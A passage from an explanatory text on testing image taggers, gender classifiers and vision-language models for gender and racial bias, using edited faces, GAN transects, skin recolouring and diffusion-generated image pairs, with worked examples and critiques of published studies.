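For the common tag, the sum of a × z(a) is −1.87 and the sum of a² is 12.44, which gives −0.15.

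Dividing by the neutral share lets the researchers compare tags of very different frequency, but it hides how many photographs are involved. The common tag appears on 60 more photographs at one end of the slider than at the other, and the rare tag on only 6 more, yet they have the same slope. The third row shows a worse problem. If the neutral count of a rare tag is 5 instead of 10, the slope doubles, even with no change at any other setting. If the neutral count is 0, the slope is undefined. Very common tags have the opposite limitation. A tag on 80% of neutral faces can't rise above 1.25 times that level, so it can never have a steep positive slope on both sides of neutral.

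Joo and Kärkkäinen publish the slopes without the neutral shares, so readers can tell which way a tag moved and by what proportion, but not how many photographs the change affected.

The last row shows the risk of extrapolating beyond the training range. The tag's frequency doesn't change between −0.67 and 0.67, yet its slope is nearly as steep as the first row's. Four of the seven gender settings lie outside the training range, and they largely determine the slope because each result is weighted in proportion to its distance from 0. When a tag's frequency follows a straight line, those four settings account for 93% of the slope.

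The network never learned what a face at a setting of 2 should look like, so it may exaggerate whatever distinguished the groups in the training pictures, such as stubble or make-up. Joo and Kärkkäinen say the results still look natural, but they describe no test in which other people judged the edited faces. Flaws at only one end of the range could distort the slope, while flaws that grow equally towards both ends would tend to cancel out. A simple check would be to recalculate each slope using only the settings between −1 and 1 and see whether it keeps its sign and rough size.

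Like the signed averages described earlier, the slope can also miss changes that cancel out.

### Which tags moved

The researchers listed a tag only if its slope was at least 0.03 in either direction. The table shows the steepest slopes for each service. A negative slope means that the service applied the tag more often to faces that looked more feminine (for gender) or to faces edited to look Black (for race).

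| Tagger | More feminine | More masculine | More Black | More white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "nurse" −0.031 | "attorney" 0.113 | none | none |
| Google | "fashion model" −0.262 | "blue-collar worker" 0.056 | none | "beauty" 0.060 |
| IBM | "anchorperson" −0.213 | "scientist" 0.254 | "woman orator" −0.690 | "careerist" 0.179 |
| Clarifai | "secretary" −0.273 | "film director" 0.342 | "democracy" −0.090 | "repair" and "beautiful" 0.074 |

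If the change follows a straight line, Clarifai's tagger gave "film director" to the most masculine versions about five times as often as to the most feminine versions of the same photographs. Within the training range, the ratio was about two.

As expected, Amazon's, Google's and IBM's taggers applied "nurse" more often to more feminine faces, but only slightly. Even Google's slope, the steepest of the three at −0.073, implies that the tag was only about a third more common at the feminine end than at the masculine end. Scrubs and hospital equipment probably determine the tag in most pictures of nurses, regardless of the face. "Secretary" and "receptionist" had slopes of about −0.27 on Clarifai's tagger, perhaps because a person at a desk could have many jobs, so the picture contains fewer clues to which one.

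IBM's tagger gave the label "gynecologist" more often to feminine faces, and "cardiologist", "radiologist" and "internist" more often to masculine ones. Contrary to stereotype, it also gave "laborer" and "workman" slightly more often to feminine faces, and "legal representative" considerably more often.

The congressional portraits left open whether Amazon's tagger called congressmen "attorney" and "executive" only because of their ties and short hair. In Joo and Kärkkäinen's edited photographs, the clothes and hair stayed the same, but these two tags became more common as the faces became more masculine, with slopes of 0.113 and 0.055. The face alone is apparently enough to shift these tags. Ties and haircuts may still have contributed to the gap in the portraits, but the slopes don't measure how much.

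### The weaker response to race

Joo and Kärkkäinen conclude that the taggers were generally less sensitive to race than to gender. Their tables list 68 tags that responded to gender and 36 that responded to race. Amazon's tagger had three tags that responded to gender and none that responded to race, Google's had seven and one, and IBM's had 39 and 17. Clarifai's counts were nearly equal, at 19 and 18, but its steepest race slope was about a quarter of its steepest gender slope.

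This comparison is less reliable than it looks, because a step of 1 on the race slider is not necessarily equivalent to a step of 1 on the gender slider, and the gender editor may have changed faces more. Editing only the face may also have weakened the race edits in particular, since the skin of the hands and hair texture are also cues to race. The researchers also made five versions instead of seven, which left them with fewer pictures for detecting small effects.

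The steepest slope in the study is a race slope, the −0.69 for IBM's "woman orator". A tag's frequency can't fall below zero, so a slope this steep means the tag was at least 2.3 times as common on at least one of the two darker versions as on the neutral face. "President of the U.S." (−0.367) and "first lady" (−0.323) came next. One possible explanation is that IBM's training pictures included many of Barack and Michelle Obama. Such narrow tags could also be rare, in which case a few dozen photographs might account for the whole effect.

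Clarifai's results are less dramatic but more worrying. It gave the tags "beautiful", "pretty", "fine-looking", "skillful" and "physician" more often to faces edited to look white, and "musician", "singer" and "cheerful" more often to faces edited to look Black. The grey T-shirt portraits showed the same gap in attractiveness tags, but the edited photographs also hold hair fixed, which makes hair a less likely explanation for the earlier gap. Smoother skin or heavier make-up on the whiter versions could still explain the gap here.

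The results for IBM's tagger don't all favour white faces. It gave "scientist", "diplomat" and "Representative" more often to faces edited to look Black.

Joo and Kärkkäinen suspect that the taggers learned their biases from online pictures. In their own collection, women made up 86% of the people in pictures of nurses, and men 92% of those in pictures of chief executives. White people made up 88.5% of the historians and 20% of the basketball players. The gender figures fit many of the slopes, and web pictures probably had some influence. But the researchers didn't have access to the companies' training data, and a skewed image search is only indirect evidence about it.

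### A thermometer tagged as a gun

A much smaller test drew an apology from Google. In April 2020, Nicolas Kayser-Bril, a journalist at the research and advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, reported that Cloud Vision had tagged a picture of a dark-skinned person with a hand-held thermometer as "gun" and a similar picture of a light-skinned person as "electronic device". An extract from the report appears in *AlgorithmWatch identifies racial bias in Google Vision Cloud algorithm; Google apologises* (Kayser-Bril, 2020).

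Those were two different photographs, so the angle of the thermometer or the background could explain the difference. AlgorithmWatch also tried something closer to an experiment, which Kayser-Bril describes in *Unchecked use of computer vision by police carries high risks of discrimination*. The testers added a coloured overlay to the hand in a photograph. On 3 April, Cloud Vision tagged the picture "gun" when the hand had dark skin and "tool" when the same hand had a light overlay.

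In a reply quoted by Kayser-Bril, Tracy Frey, a director at Google, called the result unacceptable and apologised. Frey said that Google's investigation had found objects mislabelled as firearms "across a range of skin tones", and no evidence of systemic bias related to skin tone. Google adjusted the confidence scores so that the tagger would return firearm tags more accurately.

Recolouring the skin changed the tag on this picture, which is enough to refute counterfactual invariance if the tagger always gives the same answer to the same file. It doesn't establish how often this happens, or even that skin tone itself was responsible, because a light overlay also changes the contrast between the hand and the thermometer and may blur the creases that make the hand recognisable. AlgorithmWatch could have checked this with a dark overlay on a light-skinned hand, a green overlay on both hands,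 and a few dozen other objects.

Google's reply doesn't settle the question either. Cloud Vision may have mistaken thermometers for guns in hands of every colour but done so more often in dark ones, and the extract includes no error rates by skin tone. According to Kayser-Bril's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, Cloud Vision now shows "gun" only when its confidence is very high. This should prevent many false alarms, but it would not remove any effect of skin colour on the score. For example, if darker skin raises the score for "gun" from 50 to 70, a threshold of 80 only hides the difference.

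Cloud Vision had no separate variable for skin tone, but skin tone was still part of the images it analysed. The case therefore also counters a common defence. BriefCam, whose video-analysis software several European police forces use, told Kayser-Bril that its software could not discriminate because skin tone was not one of its variables.

AlgorithmWatch later also used overlays on cartoons. A Berlin lawyer had noticed that an iPhone filed some pictures of Black people under "Animal". When the testers submitted one of the lawyer's images to Cloud Vision, it tagged the version with darker characters "mammals", but not a version with lighter ones. They then tried other cartoon characters. Kayser-Bril reports that in most cases a dark overlay on the skin was enough for Google's tagger to label the character an animal instead of a human. Frey again called the result unacceptable and said several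 teams were investigating.

The effect appeared in several images, so it is stronger evidence than the result from one image of a hand. But Kayser-Bril doesn't say how many characters the testers tried. Many cartoon animals are brown and walk upright, so a tagger's confidence might reasonably be lower for a brown cartoon figure than for a photograph of a Black person. Apple's iPhone feature seems to have been erratic in general, since it had also filed a white colleague's children under "Animal".

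### The four taggers since 2020

Nobody can now repeat *Gender Slopes* exactly, because IBM has closed Watson Visual Recognition, which produced more than half of the listed gender tags. IBM stopped accepting new users in January 2021 and set 1 December of that year as the date for deleting whatever remained.

Clarifai's tagger is probably no longer available either. *The Next Chapter* (Clarifai, 2026) announced in May that the company's core team would join the cloud company Nebius, under a deal that excludes Clarifai's older computer vision models. The post gives no closing date for those models. *Top Clarifai Alternatives in 2026* (Raidová, 2026), a blog post for Clarifai's competitor Ximilar, says that all Clarifai's services would end on 17 July 2026.

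Google and Amazon still offer image tagging. Google Cloud's list of withdrawn Vision features, last updated in February 2026, includes celebrity recognition but not label detection, which is Google's name for tagging. According to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition Image*, two related features closed to new customers in April 2026 and the other features are unaffected.

A tester could run the edited photographs through both services today, but would be testing different models from those in the study. When Google replaced its tagging model in December 2020, Google Cloud kept the old one available for only another 60 days. If the "fashion model" tag no longer depended on how feminine a face looked, the tester would know that Google's tagger had changed since the study, but could not use the old model to check whether the original slope was partly an artefact of the editing.

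## Checking that only the intended attribute changed

When Denton and colleagues added heavy make-up to a generated face, the hair sometimes changed too. This is called entanglement, which means that a generator or editor tends to change other features along with the intended one. If a tag appears after such an edit, the tagger may have responded to the make-up, the hair or both. The tester can't tell which from the tags alone, so someone has to check the pictures for unintended changes.

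### Why make-up changes the hair

A GAN learns to imitate its training photographs, including which features tend to appear together. In CelebA, heavy make-up tends to go with long hair and no beard. Denton and colleagues attribute such patterns to social conventions about how women and men should look, which celebrity photographs reflect and perhaps exaggerate. Because the generator had few examples of heavy make-up on faces with short hair or a beard, moving the latent code towards make-up also tends to move it towards the features that usually accompany it.

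Balancing the gender labels, as the researchers did, doesn't prevent this if the women who wear heavy make-up also have different hair from the women who don't.

A little algebra shows the damage this can do. Let m be the effect of make-up itself on a classifier's smile score, p the share of faces whose hair the edit lengthens, and h the effect of longer hair on the score. If the effects simply add up, then

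measured change = m + p × h.

Suppose an edit meant to change only make-up also lengthens the hair on 40% of the faces. If longer hair raises the classifier's score by 0.1 and make-up has no effect, the tester will measure an average increase of 0.04 and wrongly report that make-up affects the classifier. If make-up lowers the score by 0.04, the two effects will cancel and the tester will miss a real bias.

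Denton and colleagues proposed measuring these side effects with human viewers. A viewer would compare the original face with the altered one and record whether, say, the hair looks different. The average over many pairs is

mean of Perceive(G(z), G(z + d)),

where Perceive is 1 if the viewer sees a difference in the hair and 0 otherwise. They only sketched this test and didn't carry it out.

### Matched faces in sets of eight

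A year later, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, collected human ratings on a large scale. They used the ratings both to find the attribute directions and to check the finished pictures. All four researchers worked wholly or partly for Amazon Web Services, and they tested gender classifiers rather than taggers. They made their pictures as follows:

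1. They generated 5,000 faces with StyleGAN2, a GAN from the chip company Nvidia, trained on photographs from Flickr.
2. Online workers rated each face for gender, skin colour, hair length, age, facial hair, make-up and smiling.
3. For each attribute, the researchers fitted a linear model that predicts the ratings from the latent code. As in Denton's method, each model supplies a direction in which to move the code.
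4. They adjusted the directions so that moving along one would not change the other attributes, a step called orthogonalisation.
5. They generated 1,000 sets of eight matched faces. Each set contains every combination of pale or dark skin, short or medium-length hair, and a masculine or feminine face.

The researchers call these grids of matched faces "transects". To make one, they start from a random code and move it to a point where the models predict neutral values for skin colour, hair length and gender. From there they move to each of the eight combinations of these attributes, so the faces in a set should share a pose, an expression and a background.

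Labelling the 5,000 faces with an existing classifier would have been much cheaper than paying people, but it could have given the test faces the same sort of flaw that the researchers wanted to detect in other classifiers. For example, a classifier that had learned to treat short hair as masculine would label some short-haired women as men, and the direction for gender would then include some hair length.

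### Separating hair length from gender

A latent code of two numbers can illustrate why orthogonalisation is needed. Suppose the direction for hair length is (1, 0) and the direction for masculinity is (0.6, 0.8). Adding (1, 0) to a code raises its hair-length score by 1, as intended, but also raises its masculinity score by 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6.

A step at right angles to the masculinity direction avoids this problem. Here that step is (1, −0.75), which still raises the hair-length score by 1 but changes the masculinity score by 1 × 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.

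The corrected step is also longer, at 1.25 instead of 1. The more two attributes overlap, the further the tester has to move the code to change only one. Shen and colleagues found that if the code moves too far, the face stops looking like the same person.

In Balakrishnan and colleagues' published examples, shortening the hair without the correction made faces look more masculine, and the correction largely removed this effect. The correction made little difference to the skin-colour edits, because the skin-colour direction was already almost at right angles to the others.

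The algorithm in their supplement only partly does what they describe. It makes each direction independent only of the attributes that come earlier in the list, so it leaves the first direction unchanged. If hair length came before gender in the example above, the hair direction would still be (1, 0). Their code may differ from the published steps.

Even a correct version would guarantee only that the linear models predict no change. The models are approximations, so the face itself may still change. The researchers therefore also had people rate the finished pictures.

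### Half a million ratings

Five online workers answered each of eight questions about every picture. Seven questions covered the attributes listed above, and the eighth asked how fake the picture looked. With 5,000 faces for finding the directions and 8,000 in the transects, this came to

13,000 × 8 × 5 = 520,000 ratings.

The ratings cost about $6,200, at 1.2 cents each, and the workers finished them in about ten hours. The workers agreed with one another fairly well. For most attributes, the typical standard deviation among the five ratings of a picture was about a tenth of the scale.

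The researchers classified each picture by the workers' ratings, so a face meant to look like a woman counted as a man if the workers saw a man. Balakrishnan and colleagues point out that a generated face has no gender or age of its own, so it can only be classified by how people perceive it. They compare this to how people see the *Venus de Milo* as female although it is marble.

They then removed pictures that looked fake or that raters placed near the middle of the scale for gender, skin colour or hair length, which left 5,713 of the 8,000. They also excluded children and teenagers, because they wanted to compare their results with photographs of adults, and ended with 5,335.

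Discarding a third of the pictures weakens the design because many sets of eight must have lost members. The researchers compared error rates between groups of the remaining pictures, such as those of short-haired and long-haired women. They didn't compare each face with its own altered version, so they report no flip rates. If more pictures were discarded from some groups than from others, the groups may not match as well as the original sets did.

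Removing faces of ambiguous gender may also have made hair length look less important than it is, because a change of hair is most likely to alter a classifier's answer on those faces.

### Adjusting for an unwanted beard

Some attributes remained entangled even after these steps. Lengthening a man's hair often also gave him a beard, and Balakrishnan and colleagues think this probably explains why longer hair didn't make their classifiers misclassify more men. A beard is a strong clue that a face is male, so it could offset the effect of the hair.

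The following invented figures illustrate how that works:

| Men's hair | Share without a beard | Errors without a beard | Share with a beard | Errors with a beard | Errors overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 80% | 10% | 20% | 2% | 8.4% |
| Long | 30% | 20% | 70% | 4% | 8.8% |

Longer hair doubles the error rate both for men with beards and for men without. But the edit also gives many of the men beards, so the overall error rate barely rises. A tester who looked only at the last column would conclude that hair length hardly matters.

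Because the workers had rated facial hair, the researchers could allow for it by covariate adjustment, which estimates the effect of one feature while holding the other measured features constant. In its simplest form, they fit the equation

e = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + noise,

where e is 1 if the classifier misclassified the picture and 0 if it didn't, and each x is 1 if the picture has a certain feature, such as short hair or a beard. Each β estimates how much that feature changes the error rate. For their main results they used logistic regression, which works with the odds of an error instead. The method would also suit an image tagger if e recorded whether a tag appeared.

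The adjustment is reliable only if the equation fits the data reasonably well, includes every feature that matters, and leaves out features that depend on the one under study. For example, if raters report less make-up on darker skin because it is harder to see there, holding the make-up ratings constant would remove part of the skin-colour effect that the tester wants to measure.

After collecting the ratings, the researchers discovered that the generator tended to add earrings when they changed a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman. Nobody had rated the images for earrings, so the regression couldn't adjust for them.

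### Hair length instead of skin colour

Balakrishnan and colleagues wanted to recheck a well-known finding about gender classifiers. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru assembled the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. According to VentureBeat's *Researchers propose problematic method of using synthetic faces to test algorithms*, commercial classifiers misclassified the gender of up to 35% of the darker-skinned women, but at most 7% of the lighter-skinned women.

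That was an observational audit, and the women differed in more than skin colour. Balakrishnan and colleagues note that the lighter-skinned women in the portraits rarely had short hair. The classifiers might therefore have struggled with short hair rather than dark skin.

They trained two classifiers of their own, one on CelebA and the other on FairFace, which Joo and Kärkkäinen had assembled to be more balanced. On the parliamentary portraits, both classifiers made by far the most errors on dark-skinned women, as the commercial ones had. On the generated faces, both made more errors on women than on men, and more on short-haired women than on long-haired ones. But among faces of the same gender and hair length, skin colour had no consistent effect on the number of errors.

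The regression showed the same pattern. The researchers graph the coefficients in order of size, on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5. Facial hair comes first, followed by gender, hair length and make-up, then the age groups and expressions, with skin colour last and close to zero.

Each level of an attribute has its own coefficient in this model, so the effect of an attribute is the difference between two coefficients. For example, if the coefficients were 0.5 for short hair and −0.5 for long hair, they would differ by 1, and the odds of an error would be about 2.7 times as high for short hair as for long hair. If the error rate for long hair were 5%, it would be about 12.5% for short hair.

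| Attribute | Parliamentary portraits | Generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | More errors on women | More errors on women |
| Skin colour | More errors on dark-skinned women | Negligible effect |
| Hair length | Too few men with long hair and light-skinned women with short hair to tell | More errors on women with short hair |
| Facial hair, age | Not separated from other features | Clear effects |

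The two methods suggest different additions to the training set. A developer who saw only the parliamentary results might add photographs of dark-skinned women. The results from the generated faces suggest adding photographs of short-haired women and long-haired men of every race. They also suggest adding more children and teenagers, because the CelebA classifier often mistook baby boys for girls.

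The gender result depends partly on the classifiers' threshold. At the usual setting of 0.5, women accounted for most of the errors, but a setting of 0.8 gave the fewest errors overall. This suggests both classifiers were biased towards "male" and a developer could reduce the gap without retraining them.

The earrings make the skin-colour result less certain. The researchers acknowledge that earrings might help a classifier recognise dark-skinned women unusually well. If so, the generated faces would understate any difficulty caused by dark skin. A simple test would be to remove the earrings from the pictures and run the classifiers again.

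### Recoloured skin in real photographs

Two years earlier, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues at IBM had also concluded that skin colour wasn't the main cause, in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018). They used IBM's Watson classifier and 1,204 real portraits from the same six parliaments. They avoided GANs because these had learned from unbalanced celebrity photographs and often changed more than one feature at a time.

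The researchers separated each photograph into one channel for brightness and two for colour. Light and dark skin differed almost entirely in brightness. They changed skin tone either by adding a constant to the brightness, which is fast but can look unnatural, or by optimal transport, which rearranges the brightness values to match those of lighter or darker skin while changing the picture as little as possible. Neither method learns from a set of faces, so neither can add features such as earrings.

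Watson returned a gender score from 0 (female) to 1 (male). When the researchers lightened the skin in images of dark-skinned women, 86.6% of the scores changed by at most 0.1 with the simpler method and 76.6% with optimal transport. Darkening the skin of light-skinned women had even less effect. The researchers concluded that skin tone has a minimal effect on the classifier's decisions.

That claim may be slightly too strong. By the researchers' count, Watson originally misclassified 33 of the 212 dark-skinned women. It got 5 of those 33 right after the simpler method lightened their skin, and 9 after optimal transport did. These are small shares of all the women, but about 15% and 27% of the errors. The counts don't subtract any women whom Watson got wrong only after the change.

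*Color-Theoretic Experiments to Understand Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (Muthukumar, 2019) repeated the test on DEX, an open-source classifier. Lightening the skin corrected the result for 8 or 10 of 177 dark-skinned women, depending on the method. Both methods also moved DEX's average score slightly towards "female", as optimal transport had done with Watson. Skin tone seems to have had a small effect, but far too small to explain the gap between dark-skinned and light-skinned women.

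Muthukumar warns that recolouring a face can exaggerate or suppress its lighting, and that it doesn't preserve the natural relationship between, for instance, the colour of the nose and the cheeks. Muthukumar suggests that the ideal experiment would be to photograph the same people before and after tanning, but this would have its own problems.

### The disagreement about hair

The IBM team noticed that most of the dark-skinned women whom Watson misclassified had short hair. They could not find a convincing way to change the hair in a photograph, so they cropped it out and trained new classifiers on the faces alone. The table shows the percentage of women whom each classifier got right:

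| Classifier | Dark-skinned women | Light-skinned women |
|---|---|---|
| Watson, short hair | 75% | 90% |
| Watson, long hair | 92% | 99.5% |
| New classifier using Watson's face features, hair cropped out | 66.3% | 80.6% |
| New classifier using features from another network, hair cropped out (two settings) | 75.4% and 82.5% | 95.5% and 97.6% |

The gap between dark-skinned and light-skinned women remained without the hair, so Muthukumar and colleagues concluded that hair length did not cause it. Balakrishnan and colleagues, however, found hair length to be one of the most important attributes.

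These conclusions can both be true because they concern different questions. Cropping tests whether a gap can exist when a classifier has no information about hair, and it clearly can. The generated faces test whether hair length affects a classifier that can use it. A classifier may rely on hair when it is visible and on other unevenly distributed features when it isn't. The cropped faces also required new classifiers, whose errors can't show how Watson used hair.

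Watson's own results suggest that hair mattered to it. Its accuracy was 17 percentage points higher on dark-skinned women with long hair than on those with short hair, though these were different women. The IBM team counted 72% of the dark-skinned women as short-haired, compared with 46% of the light-skinned women. If both groups had the 46% share, the figures in the table imply that Watson's accuracy would be about 84% for dark-skinned women instead of 80%, and still 95% for light-skinned women. Hair length would then explain about 4 points of a 15-point gap. (This is only a rough estimate, because the paper's figures for hair don't fully agree with its overall accuracy rates.)

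The two teams also seem to have defined short hair differently. The IBM team put nearly half of the light-skinned women in the short-haired group, but Balakrishnan and colleagues say almost none of them had short hair. With such different definitions, the teams could get different results even from identical classifiers.

Research on face recognition, in which software judges whether two pictures show the same person, also suggests that hair matters. Bhatta (2023), in *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy*, found that the accuracy gap between women and men largely disappeared when the test pictures were balanced for how much the hairstyle covered the face. *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021), in its review of earlier work, names hairstyle as a main reason why gender classification is less accurate for women.

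### The same approach in face recognition

Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023) extended the method to this task in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*. They generated 600 imaginary people in matched sets of six, covering women and men who were meant to look Black, white or East Asian. They then varied each person's pose, lighting, age and expression, and arranged the pictures in 48,000 pairs. In a quarter of the pairs, both pictures were meant to show the same person.

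There is no record of whether two generated faces belong to the same person, so nine people judged each pair. The researchers dropped the two highest and two lowest answers and averaged the other five. Including the ratings of single pictures, they collected 555,000 annotations. The three recognition systems they tested generally made the fewest errors on white faces.

Liang and colleagues found the directions for race and gender less carefully than the earlier study did. They labelled 100,000 generated faces with a classifier instead of asking people, so any bias in that classifier could have affected the faces. One person then chose 300 of the 1,000 initial sets by checking that the faces looked realistic and matched their intended race and gender. The larger group of raters judged skin tone and gender but did not judge whether a face looked East Asian.

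### What a generator leaves out

StyleGAN2 mostly produces white-looking faces when given random codes, because most of the faces in its training photographs are white. Balakrishnan and colleagues partly corrected for this by using the human ratings to steer it towards darker skin. But steering can't add features that the generator never learned, and the researchers say they have no tool for finding which faces a generator can't make.

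Liz O'Sullivan, then technology director of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, told VentureBeat that race involves more than skin colour, and that a generator trained mainly on white people may leave out other features more common on Black faces. The results might then not apply to real Black people.

The IBM study provides some support for this objection. After testing skin tone and hair, Muthukumar and colleagues used a method that finds the smallest part of a picture that is enough to produce the classifier's answer. For women, the method often highlighted the lips, eyes and cheeks. They suggest that the accuracy gap comes from make-up and from differences in these features between women of African and European descent.

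If they are right, a generator that darkened the skin but kept a typically European face would produce the result Balakrishnan and colleagues found. Skin colour would appear to make no difference, but the classifier would still fail more often on real women of African descent. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that skin colour alone has little effect on these two classifiers, but much weaker evidence that the classifiers treat Black and white women equally.

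Generators can also leave visible flaws, or artefacts, such as smeared hair or stray fingers beside a face. Testers can remove the obvious cases by discarding pictures that people rate as fake, but Balakrishnan and colleagues caution that even subtle artefacts can change a classifier's output. If edits towards dark skin leave more artefacts than edits towards pale skin, the tester may mistake a response to the artefacts for a response to skin colour.

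A useful control is to run every original picture through the editor without changing the attribute. If the tags on this control version differ from those on the original, the editing process is affecting the tagger. Comparing the edited picture with the control version removes the effects of processing that both share, but not the effects of artefacts that appear only when the attribute changes.

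### What human raters miss

Raters are good at detecting small changes that occur across many pictures. On a scale from 0 to 1, with five ratings per picture and a standard deviation of 0.1, the average rating of one picture has a standard error of about 0.045. That is too large to detect a smile that widened by 0.02 in a single pair. Across 1,000 pairs, the standard error of the average difference is only about 0.002 if the rating errors are independent, so the tester could easily detect the same change.

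Averaging ratings doesn't remove a bias the raters share. If most of them see the same expression as less friendly on a darker face, their ratings will show a change in the smile even if the mouth is identical. The descriptions Otterbacher and colleagues collected also varied with the race and gender of the person pictured. Liang and colleagues couldn't ensure that their raters came from different parts of the world, which matters because people tend to be better at telling apart faces from their own group.

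Raters also answer only the questions they are asked, as the earrings showed, so they may not report other differences. Before writing the questions, a tester can reduce this risk by having a few people compare pairs and describe any difference they notice. For an image tagger, the questions should cover clothes, objects and the background as well as the face, since any of them can change the tags.

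The raters' answers can help to interpret the flips. Suppose a tester adds make-up to 200 portraits, and raters report that the hair also changed in 60 of them. The tag "smile" flips in 24 of those 60 pairs and in 7 of the other 140. The overall flip rate is 15.5%, but it is 5% where the hair stayed the same. The lower figure is better evidence of make-up's effect, although it may not hold for everyone. If the edit mostly lengthened short hair, the other 140 portraits would mainly show people whose hair was already long, and the tester would still know little about how make-up affects the tags of people with short hair.

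## Image pairs made with diffusion models

The GANs of 2019 could draw faces but not settings such as a hospital ward, and the Fader network could alter only the skin of a face in an existing photograph. A diffusion model, the kind of generator behind Stable Diffusion, can follow a written description to draw a female nurse in scrubs in a corridor, and then draw much the same scene with a male nurse. Testers can therefore study occupations and settings without having to find photographs. But the generator also controls the clothes and the room, and it may have learned to draw male and female nurses in different clothes.

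Researchers have mostly used such pictures to test vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and reply in sentences. Two replies about the same picture rarely match word for word, so these tests must compare replies by something other than exact wording.

### From noise to a nurse

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. Training repeats three steps:

1. Take a captioned photograph x and mix it with random noise n, like the static on an old television. The result is √a × x + √(1 − a) × n, where a lower value of a means more noise.
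2. Have the network predict n from the noisy picture, the caption and the value of a.
3. Adjust the network so that its prediction comes closer to n.

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.8, its noise is −0.5 and a is 0.64. The noisy value is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.34. A network that predicted the noise perfectly could recover the original brightness, since (0.34 + 0.3) / 0.8 = 0.8.

To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and a prompt such as "a photo of a female nurse". Its first prediction is rough, so it removes only a little of the noise and predicts again, often for a few dozen rounds. The early rounds largely determine the layout, and the later ones fill in the details.

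The prompt affects the picture through cross-attention. In each round, the network computes a weight for each word in each region of the picture. The weights for one word form a map, and the map for "nurse" might cover the figure in the middle.

### Changing one word

Replacing "female" with "male" in a prompt for a picture of a nurse in a corridor can change the corridor as well as the nurse. To prevent this, Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023), in *SocialCounterfactuals*, used Prompt-to-Prompt, which shares cross-attention maps between the pictures so that the new word changes the person while most of the layout stays the same.

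The tester has to choose how many rounds share their maps. If nearly all do, the intended change may not appear, but if few do, the background changes too. No single setting suits every picture, so the researchers made 100 versions of each set, choosing the shared portion of rounds at random between 10% and 90%, and kept the best.

Each caption named one of 260 occupations and two of three attributes: race (six options), gender (two) and physical description (skinny, obese, young, old or tattooed). Each combination had four wordings, for a total of 54,080 captions and 5.4 million generated pictures. The final collection keeps 170,832 of the pictures, about 3%, in sets that show the same scene with different people.

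Most of the filtering relied on CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a text or another picture. Pictures in a set had to score at least 0.2 for similarity, a lenient threshold, because CLIP usually scores even unrelated photographs higher. Another filter discarded sets in which CLIP could not detect the intended race, gender or physique in enough of the pictures. The researchers checked a sample of race and gender sets by eye and found that this filter had raised the share of pictures that matched their captions from 90.8% to 97.5%.

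That check gives some assurance that the intended change was made, but it doesn't detect unintended changes. The filter may favour stereotyped pictures, because CLIP more easily recognises a woman as a woman if she has long hair and make-up. Many vision-language models also use CLIP to process pictures, so the filter may select people who are unusually easy for those models to classify.

Howard, Madasu and colleagues first used the pictures to test image search. They searched for "a construction worker" among pictures of construction workers from all 12 combinations of race and gender, and examined the top 12 results. Their measure, MaxSkew, is the natural logarithm of the most over-represented group's share divided by its fair share. If that group takes three places instead of one, MaxSkew is ln 3, or 1.1. All six systems tested had substantial skew, but some skew is unavoidable with so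 few results. If a system picked 12 pictures at random, some group would get three or more places about 69% of the time.

### Editing by instruction

The other method edits an existing picture according to a written instruction. InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model trained on pairs of pictures from before and after an edit, accepts instructions such as "turn her into a male". Newer general-purpose models from Google and OpenAI can edit real photographs in the same way.

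An editing instruction doesn't specify everything that should stay the same. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) asked one Google model and one OpenAI model to make 1,002 generated faces look Hispanic, Asian, Black or white, and gay or straight. In a pilot, the models sometimes signalled sexual orientation by adding a partner or a rainbow flag, so the researchers forbade both. Image classifiers could still tell the "gay" versions from the "straight" ones with 83% to 88% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers randomly split pictures made with the same request into two groups, accuracy stayed near 50%.

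Sexual orientation has no fixed appearance, so the editors had evidently added stereotyped cues. The classifiers did even better at telling "Hispanic" from "white" pictures, at 99.8%, but this is less informative because the request implied a visible change. A more useful test for race or gender would be to cut the person out of every picture and train a classifier on what remains. If it can still predict the person's race or gender, the edit has changed the background too.

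Image-editing models also refuse some requests, which can unbalance a set of pairs. OpenAI's model refused about 24% of Datta and colleagues' requests even after five tries, and it refused Asian and Hispanic versions more often than Black and white ones. Google's model refused 5 of 8,016 requests.

The choice of original image also affects the test. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) found that a classifier labeled as white more than 96% of the people two recent Google and OpenAI models generated from neutral prompts. If a tester generates "a person in scrubs" and then edits the person's race, the white version will usually be the unedited original, and only the other versions will have editing artifacts. It is safer to use originals that show each group in turn.

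### A doctor or a nurse

Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024), in *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, made a much smaller collection, called PAIRS, with 50 scenes and four pictures of each. One scene shows a person in hospital scrubs. It illustrates the whole procedure:

1. The researchers chose a scene that fits two jobs, one that mostly men hold and one that mostly women hold. A person in scrubs could be a doctor or a nurse.
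2. They asked the image generator Midjourney for a picture of the scene, then used its "variation" command with revised prompts until they had a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman and a white man in nearly the same setting.
3. They compared the four pictures by eye and accepted small differences that they judged irrelevant.
4. They asked each vision-language model whether the person was a doctor or a nurse, telling it to choose only one, and repeated the question three times for each picture.
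5. They scored the job that mostly men hold as 1, the other job as −1, and a refusal or any other answer as 0, and averaged the scores for men and for women.

The table shows how this works with invented answers:

| Person in scrubs | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White man | doctor | doctor | doctor | 1 |
| White woman | nurse | nurse | nurse | −1 |
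| Black man | doctor | nurse | doctor | 0.33 |
| Black woman | nurse | could be either | nurse | −0.67 |

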